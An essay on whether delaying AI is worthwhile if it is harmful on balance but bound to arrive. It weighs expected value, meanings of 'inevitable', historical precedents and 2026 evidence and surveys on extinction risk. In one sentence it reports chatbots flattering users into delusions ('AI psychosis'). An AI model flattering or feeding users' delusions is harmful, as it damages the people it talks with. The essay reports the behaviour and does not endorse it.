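# Is it worth slowing AI down if it is harmful on balance and will arrive anyway?

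## The argument and its four claims

People who propose slowing down artificial intelligence want more capable AI to arrive later than it would if companies and governments carried on as they are, but they disagree about how much later, by what means and for whose sake. Some of them believe that AI will do more harm than good, that nobody can keep it away forever, and that it is still worth delaying. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) responds to the objection that there is no point in postponing what will happen anyway by noting that everyone will die some day, and nobody takes that as a reason to die today. The argument works for death because the years before it are worth having and waiting does not usually make the death worse. It is harder to say whether both are true of AI.

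Much of the dispute concerns superintelligence, but the argument does not depend on superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest (Wikipedia, *Nick Bostrom*). Someone who expects only better chatbots and software agents can still think them harmful on balance and want them to arrive later.

The question has become practical by December 2026 because the people who build the most capable systems have taken up part of the argument. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, all within nine hours according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's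 most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei and Altman renewed the call on 30 November, two weeks after Anthropic made the biggest stock-market debut in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had remarked before the debut that the company asking for a slower race was winning it. Both companies are still building AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but also ask for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Building AI and asking for slower progress are compatible if AI is worth having and worth having later. The argument above is different because it starts from the premise that AI is harmful on balance, which neither Amodei nor Altman believes.

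### Four claims and the evidence for each

The argument, taken apart, consists of four claims:

1. A technology can be normal and still net harmful.
2. AI's expected value is negative.
3. Nobody can prevent AI's eventual arrival.
4. Delay is nonetheless worth its cost.

A normal technology changes society through the same processes as electricity or the internet and stays under human control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is one. A technology is net harmful if it leaves a stated group worse off over a stated time than the group would have been without it. The claim that a technology can be both normal and net harmful counters the argument that AI will turn out well because technology always has and AI is like other technologies. Supporting the claim requires historical evidence, such as the death rates and living standards of people who were alive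 while farming or factories spread. One clear case is enough to show that a normal technology can be net harmful, but no number of cases would show that AI is.

Evidence about AI's own expected value has to come from measurements of AI's effects so far on work, health and security, and from surveys and forecasts for the rest. This claim is the least comfortable of the four to argue about, because nobody has observed the outcomes that affect that value most, human extinction and the cure of most diseases.

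We need to clarify the claim that AI will eventually arrive before we can test it against facts. People use "inevitable" to mean several different things, and the facts that support one meaning (how many companies can build such systems, at what price, with whose chips) may be irrelevant to another. Finally, judging whether delay is worthwhile means comparing AI's arrival at two different dates. Models of timing and rivalry are relevant to that comparison, as is the record of technologies that societies have held back. A campaign for delay also burdens people who would rather have AI sooner, which raises an ethical question that modeling can't settle.

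The other claims on the list imply nothing about delay. A person can think that AI is harmful and bound to come, and still oppose delay because they think a later arrival would be worse.

### Expected value and the value of delay

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of leaving a population better off by 10 units of well-being and a 10% chance of a disaster that costs it 200. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

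0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = 9 − 20 = −11

AI will probably turn out well, but its expected value is still negative. The argument therefore doesn't need the stronger claim that AI will probably do more harm than good, because a small chance of a large enough catastrophe is sufficient.

The value of delay is the value of arrival at the later date minus the value of arrival at the earlier date. Keep the same stakes, and let a wait of five years change only the chance of disaster:

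| Chance of disaster if it arrives now | Expected value now | Chance of disaster in five years | Expected value then | Value of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −11 | 5% | −0.5 | +10.5 |
| 10% | −11 | 15% | −21.5 | −10.5 |
| 4% | +1.6 | 2% | +5.8 | +4.2 |

The numbers are invented, but each row corresponds to a position that people hold. In the top row, safety research during the delay improves the outcome. In the middle row, a careless rival takes the lead during the delay, making a technology that was already bad in expectation worse. The bottom row is close to Amodei's view that the technology is worth having at either date and better at the later one. So neither "AI is bad in expectation" nor "delay is good" implies the other.

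The table leaves out the effects of the five-year wait, and much of the disagreement is about what those effects would be. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) counts the deaths that would occur during the wait. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that worked as hoped might save many of the people who would otherwise die later. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that delay would lead to more deaths only if superintelligence would not kill the same people anyway. It argues that the sick have a better chance if humanity holds off, because medical research can continue without superintelligence.

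A commenter on the forum post *Guys I might be an e/acc* (an e/acc wants technology to advance faster) argues for delay without assuming that waiting makes AI safer. If a pause left the probability of doom unchanged and only delayed an inevitable extinction by ten years, the commenter would still think pausing was an easy choice. The post counted deaths, and the commenter objects that by this measure it is better for everybody to die now than in a hundred years, because fewer people would die in total. Counting years of life avoids this absurd result, and ten more years for everyone alive is an enormous good. This is the simplest form of the argument for delay, but it is a special case because it assumes that extinction is inevitable. If AI has a fair chance of going well, a ten-year delay also postpones its benefits, and some people die before those benefits arrive.

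### Harmful to whom, for how long, and compared with what

Every claim that AI is "negative" depends on unstated choices about which people to count, over what period, and compared with what alternative. Changing any of these choices can change the answer from negative to positive.

In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, Manheim (2026) argues that agriculture and industry harmed the vast majority of the people they immediately affected, but does not dispute that later generations gained. These are transition harms, meaning losses to people who live while a technology spreads. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or will exist in any case. An impersonal view also includes the good of possible future people, who may be so numerous that their good outweighs that of everyone now living.

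Manheim thinks the person-affecting view favours caution, because people alive today do not want this revolution. Bostrom adopts the same standard and reaches nearly the opposite result, that people now living can expect longer lives if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, even at a high risk of catastrophe. They disagree about what will happen. Manheim expects years of upheaval, while Bostrom puts great weight on medicine that could stop ageing. The group whose interests count may also have to include the AI systems themselves. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual case for delay only looks utilitarian. To favour delay, a consistent utilitarian would need a further premise, such as that the AIs we create will not be conscious in a way that matters morally, or that misaligned ones will cause immense suffering.

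The period being judged matters just as much. Manheim offers odds of two to one that, if AI enthusiasts agree in 2040 that the future with superintelligence has turned out at least moderately good, there will also be wide agreement that AI was clearly net negative for some period along the way. Someone who calls AI harmful and someone who calls it beneficial could then both be right, if the first means that period and the second means the century.

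AI can be compared with at least three alternatives: no AI, later AI, and AI that arrives on the same date but is better governed. Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence has risks too, since people go on dying in it and other dangerous technologies go on improving. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. The argument about delay is complicated by its own premises, because "net harmful" compares AI with its absence, and anyone who concedes that AI will come regardless has conceded that its absence can't last. People can still choose when AI arrives and how to build it. Changing one doesn't necessarily change the other, since an audit law might make AI safer without delaying it, and a pause might pass without anyone using the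 time.

### Three senses of "inevitable"

Calling AI inevitable can mean predicting that it will exist some day. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a general version of this prediction. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, it holds that humanity will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, unless scientific and technological development stops. The conjecture doesn't specify whether "eventually" means 2028 or 2300. Borretti objects that the word covers the entire future, in which almost anything will happen, including human extinction, and so lets a claim about the distant future pass as a reason for acting now.

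In another sense, the date itself cannot be moved. Only this sense of the three would make delay pointless, and it is much harder to defend. Borretti proposes the term "n-inevitable" for something that is bound to happen within n years. He denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable, because very few companies and people can advance the frontier, and they need hundreds of billions of dollars to do it. Even if he were wrong, delay could still be possible. If superintelligence were bound to come within ten years but would come in two if left alone, it could still be delayed by up to eight years. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes it as a bad mental habit to conclude that because AI cannot be stalled forever, it can be stalled for essentially no time at all.

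Or the speaker may mean that no single actor can stop it. If one company or country gives up, its rivals can continue without it. But they might still be able to stop or slow down together if each had reason to trust the others.

All three appear within a few lines of each other in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026. Amodei writes that powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the moment humanity invented the transistor, that stopping or even substantially slowing it is "fundamentally untenable", and that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. The claim about slowing depends on a further premise, that authoritarian states would carry on and nobody could make them stop. The remark about the transistor does not support it. The further premise is about politics, which may change. Amodei left room for a "slight moderation" if democracies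 denied those states chips for a few years, and by September he was asking for a slower pace.

### Forms of slowdown

A slowdown is any deliberate act that delays the arrival of more capable AI. Grace lists three broad kinds: slowing progress in general, as when funding declines; shifting effort from dangerous work to safer work; and halting some category of system until there is strong confidence in its safety.

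The most modest way to slow AI down is to withhold labour or money. Researchers can resign or refuse certain projects, and investors can put their funds elsewhere. Isaac reported that an Anthropic employee quit over safety a few days before Amodei's September essay. One resignation probably won't change when AI arrives, and critics can object that somebody else will do the work. That objection is weaker in this field than in most if Borretti is right that so few people can advance frontier AI that the same ones keep moving from company to company.

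A pause stops work on more capable models for a time. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Pacing lets capability keep rising, but at a limited rate. The limit can be a waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants companies to wait before using a new model to help develop its successor. It can also depend on capability, as in OpenAI's proposal that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each successive threshold.

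Governments can do any of this by agreement. Under a plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" and spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. But Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long wait. On that reading, even their ban is a delay.

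## History: technologies that harmed the people who lived through their arrival

### The normal technology thesis

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that today's AI is a tool, and that thinking of it as a humanlike mind does not help explain its effects on society. They predict that this will stay true for the foreseeable future. They also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because after somebody invents a better method, companies still have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. They recommend that people keep control of AI without drastic policies and build resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen shocks. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

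AI could do a lot of damage even if it is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to have the drawbacks of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. They also list mass job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding as risks. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that "normal" does not mean predictable. Cars and social media changed society in ways that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot feeds a user's delusions, has already surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people predicted has not materialised. *Understanding AI as a social technology* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for sweeping social consequences but don't argue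 in much detail about what those would be.

In May 2026, Manheim argued that the historical precedents for AI were bad for the people who lived through them. He accepts that AI may be a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and notes that they themselves compare it to the Industrial Revolution. He says farming brought about ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives, and industry brought roughly a century of crowding, pollution and disease. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing about the value of advancing progress, starts from the long-term record of longer, freer and richer lives. Manheim objects that this leaves out the transitions. Archaeologists and economic historians have studied both transitions closely enough to test his claims.

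### Early farmers

Archaeologists can use bones to estimate how tall prehistoric people were, and so how well they lived, because children who often go hungry or fall ill grow less. A systematic review cited in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found falling stature in 14 analyses of populations in Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. The fall seems to have been especially large in South Asia, where men's average height fell by about 9 centimetres after people began producing their own food, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*.

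The usual explanation, which *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* describes as an emerging consensus, combines diet and infection. Farmers faced a higher risk of famine and ate a narrower range of nutrients than hunter-gatherers, and living in permanent settlements exposed them to more infectious diseases. Several studies have found more signs of malnutrition and infection on early farmers' skeletons, and children in farming societies generally start work earlier than hunter-gatherers' children, as *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* reports.

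*Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) reconstructs the height, body mass and limb proportions of 407 adults from foraging and farming populations in Central and Southeast Europe. It found that growth suffered when farming arrived and then recovered gradually over 6,000 years, which is shorter than Manheim's ten thousand years but longer than recorded history.

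Health seems to explain only part of the fall in height. In some regions people stayed the same height or grew taller. In Europe, part of the difference was genetic. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimated height from ancient DNA and found that European hunter-gatherers had genes for greater height, and that this genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived. A skeleton can therefore be shorter than earlier ones from the same place because it came from a different population, even without hunger or illness. Larger families may also have contributed. Farming women had children at shorter intervals, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* raises the possibility that their bodies put energy into reproduction that would otherwise have gone into growth. Bone lesions are also an ambiguous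 sign of health, because they take time to form and somebody who dies quickly of an infection has none from it.

Larger families also complicate the question of whom farming harmed. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and nearly everyone in them existed only because farming had changed who met, who had children and how many children survived. On a person-affecting view, farming did not make those people worse off, because without it they would not have lived. On that view it could have harmed only the first generation or two, who would have existed anyway. The evidence about them is weaker, and in some places it points the other way. *Life History Transitions* mentions cases in which people became slightly taller at first and the long decline came later. There is good evidence that farming lowered average health for thousands of years, but much less evidence that it hurt the people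 alive when it arrived. If AI's bad period lasts for years instead of millennia, though, nearly all of the harm will fall on people who are already alive.

### Industrial Britain

Manheim's claim that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840 cannot be right. About 6.9 million people in Great Britain had an occupation in 1841, according to Vision of Britain's *Total employed in all industries*, or about 37% of a population of about 18.5 million. That includes ploughmen and housemaids, and nearly all of the 6.9 million would have had to work in factories for Manheim's figure to be correct. The mistake probably comes from a statistic about employment, since manufacturing accounted for 36% of jobs in England and Wales in 1841, according to official figures reported by The Independent. If the same share held for Great Britain, that would be about 2.5 million people, or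 13% of the population, and many of them were tailors, shoemakers and weavers who worked at home or in small workshops.

The census missed some factory workers. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) traced children from the age certificates and school attendance records of cotton factories to their entries in the 1851 census, and found that the census under-reported child labour in factories. By the early nineteenth century England had more than a million child workers, including about 350,000 aged between seven and ten, according to estimates in The Independent's *Revealed*. Some factory owners recruited children from urban workhouses because local adults were scarce. But no plausible correction brings the number of factory workers close to a third of the population. Industry affected most Britons in other ways, through wages, prices and the growth of towns.

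The towns were deadly, but historians disagree about whether industry made them deadlier. Manheim writes that mortality "shot up" in the middle of the century, especially among children. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argue that the industrial cities went through a mortality crisis in the 1830s and 1840s. Davenport (2021), responding to them in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, finds no robust evidence of a major fall in urban life expectancy between about 1830 and 1850. More small children did die, but this happened in the countryside as well as the towns and continued until the 1860s, which makes it hard to blame on factories.

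Town life was already dangerous before industrialisation, when deaths in London cancelled out about half of the natural growth of England's population, according to an estimate in Cambridge Network's *Cities of dreams... and death*. Survival in cities improved enormously after 1750, but national life expectancy stagnated between 1820 and 1870. *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* (Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor, 2018) describes the role of the northern industrial cities in this stagnation as one of the longest-running debates in English economic history.

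Migration to towns could by itself have lowered average life expectancy substantially. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people live for 45 years on average in the country and 30 in town. If the share of people living in towns rises from 20% to 50%, average life expectancy falls from 42 years to 37.5, even though it hasn't changed in either place. Industry would still be responsible for the fall if its jobs drew people to town. But many migrants chose to go, and some may have judged the wages worth the risk.

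*Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) reports that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. Real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, so someone who started work at fifteen in 1800 was forty-five before the average wage rose. Between 1840 and 1900 real wages rose by 123%, faster than output per worker. In Allen's model, new technology first raised the demand for capital, which pushed up profits, and wages caught up only after capitalists had reinvested enough of those profits.

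Feinstein, in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, produced the wage series behind the 12%. After adjusting for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, he concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Other economic historians have built more cheerful series from different records of pay and prices. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, sets out the rival figures:

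| Whose estimate | Rise in British real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, with his own cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates, but also rejects the idea that industrialists took workers' share of the gains. The price of British cloth fell much faster than workers' cost of living, so wages rose more relative to the goods employers sold than to the goods workers bought. Measured against the prices of what the economy produced, wages roughly kept up with productivity, and labour's share of national income rose from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen's series has it falling to 44%. Crafts concludes that this period is not a precedent for AI enriching owners at workers' expense.

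All four estimates are positive, so average wages do not show that industry left workers worse off than their grandparents. But net harm depends on how workers would have fared without industry. Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice as fast as the pre-industrial economy could have supported without a fall in wages. Based on how wages had responded to population in earlier times, Crafts estimates that this growth would have cut them by about 25%. Instead they rose by 11.6%, which suggests that industry may have prevented a steep fall. The comparison is less favourable if industry itself encouraged people to marry earlier and have more children, since some of the population growth would then not have happened without it.

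Heights suggest a worse outcome than wages do. *Height, Health and History* (Floud, Wachter and Gregory, 1990) used military records and found that men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century were shorter than those born just before them. *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz, 2017) warns that such records can mislead because the army took volunteers. When civilian jobs paid better, healthier men had less reason to enlist, so recruits could become shorter even if the population did not.

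Manheim's claim that industry harmed the vast majority of those it immediately affected goes further than the British evidence supports. There is a good case that child labourers and many families in the new towns were made worse off. The average worker seems to have gained a little, very slowly, and might well have become worse off without industry.

### Cigarettes and vaccines

Cigarettes are a much clearer example of a normal technology that did more harm than good. Machines made them cheap in the 1880s, and they spread through shops and advertising like any other consumer product. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Richard Doll and colleagues, 2004) reports a study that followed 34,439 male British doctors for fifty years from 1951. Among those born between 1900 and 1930, men who kept smoking cigarettes died about ten years younger on average than men who had never smoked. The World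 Health Organization's 2008 *Report on the Global Tobacco Epidemic* estimated that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. The pleasure of smoking counts as a benefit, but it would have to be worth a decade of life to outweigh the harm.

Unlike farming and industry, cigarettes brought later generations no great benefit to offset the harm. They also show how misleading early evidence about a technology can be, because lung cancer takes decades to develop. Anyone assessing cigarettes in 1910 would have seen a popular product and few deaths. Manheim makes the same point about AI's benefits so far. Farming first brought more food and industry first brought jobs and cheap goods, but the serious trouble came later. Cigarettes give the argument the one clear case it needs of a technology that was harmful on balance, but a single product with one main use is a weak guide to a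 general-purpose technology.

Other technologies helped people from the start. Manheim's main examples are vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control, with refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles as arguable additions. Some vaccines have hurt people, such as an early one against the respiratory virus RSV that made the disease worse, but he treats those cases as failures of the technology rather than effects of a technology that worked. He argues that "directly good things are good", as when a vaccine protects the person who receives it, while technologies that change production or coordination, or that give some groups more power, tend to benefit people who are already powerful at the expense of everyone else. For example, a plough produces a surplus that a king can tax.

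This fits Manheim's cases but fits others less well. Cigarettes harmed their users directly, with no king involved. Electricity changed production and coordination about as much as anything has, yet a commenter on the essay argued that it immediately benefited the people who got connected and did little harm to those who had to wait. Manheim conceded that electrification was arguable. Another commenter claimed that sanitation had harmed countries that got it before they had productive farms, because their populations outgrew their food supply. Manheim was doubtful without data to support the claim.

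The explanation is also hard to apply to AI, which fits both categories. An AI system that finds a new antibiotic is directly good, as a vaccine is, but the same system or a similar one may also replace workers, watch citizens or run a bureaucracy.

### What the precedents can support

Farming and industry led Manheim to this view, so they cannot also test it independently. To widen the sample, he asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. Besides those two, it listed writing, iron, and electricity together with computing and telecommunications. When he asked about their near-term effects, the answers left out the harms, so he asked instead whether there was a plausible case that each had been net negative for most of the people immediately affected. ChatGPT gave one for each. He calls this "an admittedly leading question" and notes that ChatGPT had information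 about his earlier work, which further biases the answers. The answers are only arguments that somebody could make. For example, early writing mostly served palaces, temples and tax collectors, which may have meant more efficient extraction from everybody else. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it as archaeologists have measured early farmers' bones.

The first question is also biased, because asking for the largest transformations of society selects technologies that rearranged work and power. Given his explanation, he would expect those to hurt people. The list leaves out vaccines and sanitation, although few inventions have done more for the people who received them. If he had asked which technologies most changed a child's chance of survival, the sample would have looked far more reassuring.

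A forecast based on history also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. Manheim considers two classes, technological revolutions and cases in which a smarter species evolved. Even if technological revolutions are the right class, he admits that they are so few and so different from each other that people's beliefs about AI itself could easily outweigh the starting probability. His guess about how long the harm would last has the same problem. The bad period lasted 10,000 years for farming and about 100 for industry, and he suggests that AI might continue the trend with a single terrible year, but almost any trend would fit only two earlier cases.

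Manheim gives modest odds of two to one, or about 67%, that there will be a clearly net negative period. These odds assume a good outcome by 2040, so they exclude scenarios in which AI goes badly. He says he could be wrong if the bad period lasts for weeks instead of years, or if a well-behaved superintelligence arrives so quickly that it provides for workers before it takes their jobs. The bet also requires only that some period be net negative, so Manheim could win it because of one dreadful year even if the transition as a whole left most people alive at the time better off. It therefore gives only limited support to the claim that AI's expected value is negative, even for people now living.

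A slower transition might have hurt fewer people. Manheim credits part of the later improvement in British towns to John Snow's discovery of how cholera spread in 1854, London's new sewers and the Public Health Act of 1875. If the towns had grown more slowly, fewer people would have lived in them before these changes. But a commenter pointed out that Rome had built aqueducts well over a thousand years earlier, and doubted that London needed to wait so long for better sewers. More time would have helped only if people had used it to build them. Derek Thompson, a journalist who argues that AI looks normal so far, considers an early period of chaos before regulation normal too, and gives American meatpacking and coal mining as examples. This is fair as history, but workers in those industries were still harmed during that period.

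### The reply that AI is not normal

All of this assumes that AI will resemble earlier technologies such as the plough and the steam engine. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, rejects that assumption in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overcome most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. It also thinks that they focus on the wrong users, such as hospitals and courts, which adopt new tools cautiously. It expects the most aggressive users to set the pace, and thinks the most important of these are AI companies, governments and armies.

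The two sides disagree even about how much doctors already use chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that if institutions take decades to absorb AI, the delay reflects how institutions work, and the change could still be unlike any before it. Earlier general-purpose technologies gave human minds better tools for acting on the world, whereas AI does the thinking. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* adds that even the future Narayanan forecasts, in which AI automates a large part of human work, would be highly abnormal. If these critics are right, the history of farming and industry gives little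 reason for either comfort or alarm, and the argument about AI's expected value has to rest on evidence about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system. Improving an AI's design does not shorten a clinical trial or reform an agency. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

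By November 2026 they were giving that possibility more attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. They expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

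The title refers to a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks that limit its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same quadrant, because they too treat capability as what matters and see slowing it as the main way to keep society safe. People in the opposite quadrant treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want technology to fit around them. People in the missing quadrant take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. If told that AI will cure diseases, they would agree that clinical trials are the bottleneck and then ask how to make trials faster.

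Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can give people valuable time to shape a technology's effects. But if the normal technology thesis is right that AI's benefits and harms arise mostly when people use it, then holding back new models is only one way to gain that time, and reforming the institutions that use them may do more good. They also think delay does harm when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Their example is the resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers.

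## Measurements, surveys and forecasts: is AI's expected value negative?

### What people have measured by late 2026

Driverless cars provide the clearest measured benefit of AI so far. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The cars still make mistakes, and California barred them from freeways in November after several entered a construction closure. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, but that is a tiny share of American car journeys, so it can't yet have prevented many injuries.

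The economic gains are harder to see. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because roughly three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. The simulation leaves out any gain in productivity, so both estimates would be the same if nobody ever used the data centres.

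If AI makes workers more productive, output per hour should eventually rise faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Furman sees some signs of an effect from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that the recent improvement in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

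A more hopeful reading relies on the J-curve. Companies that adopt a new technology first have to retrain people and reorganise their work, which costs money but produces nothing that the statistics count, so measured productivity lags before it rises. Economists at the New York Fed (2026) use the curve to explain why the gains may come late while some costs, such as more expensive memory chips, are already visible. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February that a Stanford economist thought the upward part of the curve had started, since productivity growth had doubled in 2025. The figures for late 2026 don't show further acceleration, but they don't refute the J-curve, because it doesn't specify how long the flat part lasts.

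Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. But people also buy products that harm them, such as cigarettes, and revenue doesn't account for harm to anyone who isn't a customer.

Employment has changed little overall. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. The people laid off are unlikely to be the ones filling those construction jobs. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on workers early in their careers. Furman worries that in a recession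 companies might lay people off because of AI and never rehire them, according to International Business Times' *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*.

Workers' share of the economy is also shrinking. The International Business Times reported in December that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This resembles what Allen found in industrial Britain, where profits rose before wages did. But workers' share was falling long before chatbots came into use, and nobody has established how much of the latest fall AI caused.

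The most dramatic measured change is in research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The value of this to people who aren't mathematicians is hard to estimate. Some of the results may lead to better engineering in twenty years, but most will probably never affect anybody's health or income.

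Cyberattacks are the best documented of AI's harms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, although it isn't always clear what tools an attacker used.

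Biological weapons are a much greater worry, and the best experiment on this risk is fairly reassuring. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), had 153 novices attempt a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, and gave a randomly chosen group help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks. The result applies to novices using mid-2025 models. It doesn't rule out a small effect, and a trained biologist with a 2026 model might benefit much more.

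Other harms are real but difficult to add up. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) lists deepfakes, badly treated data workers, unpaid use of creators' work, deadlier warfare and AI's energy use. There is no agreed way to weigh a deepfake against a prevented car crash. Measurements so far are compatible with AI being slightly good or slightly bad for the people now living with it, and show no sign of a large effect in either direction.

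### What researchers and the public expect

The newest large survey of AI researchers is the fourth by AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. It took place in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues, got a response rate of 10%, and analysed answers from 1,580 respondents. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18%.

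Estimates vary widely around the median. A quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. The researchers also disagree about how fast AI should progress. When AI Impacts asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current speed. Some must think the risk is substantial without wanting a slowdown.

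The same researchers can look gloomy or cheerful depending on the question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their average answers, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, were:

| Long-run effect on humanity | Mean probability |
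|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% |
| On balance good | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 18% |
| Extremely bad, for example human extinction | 9% |

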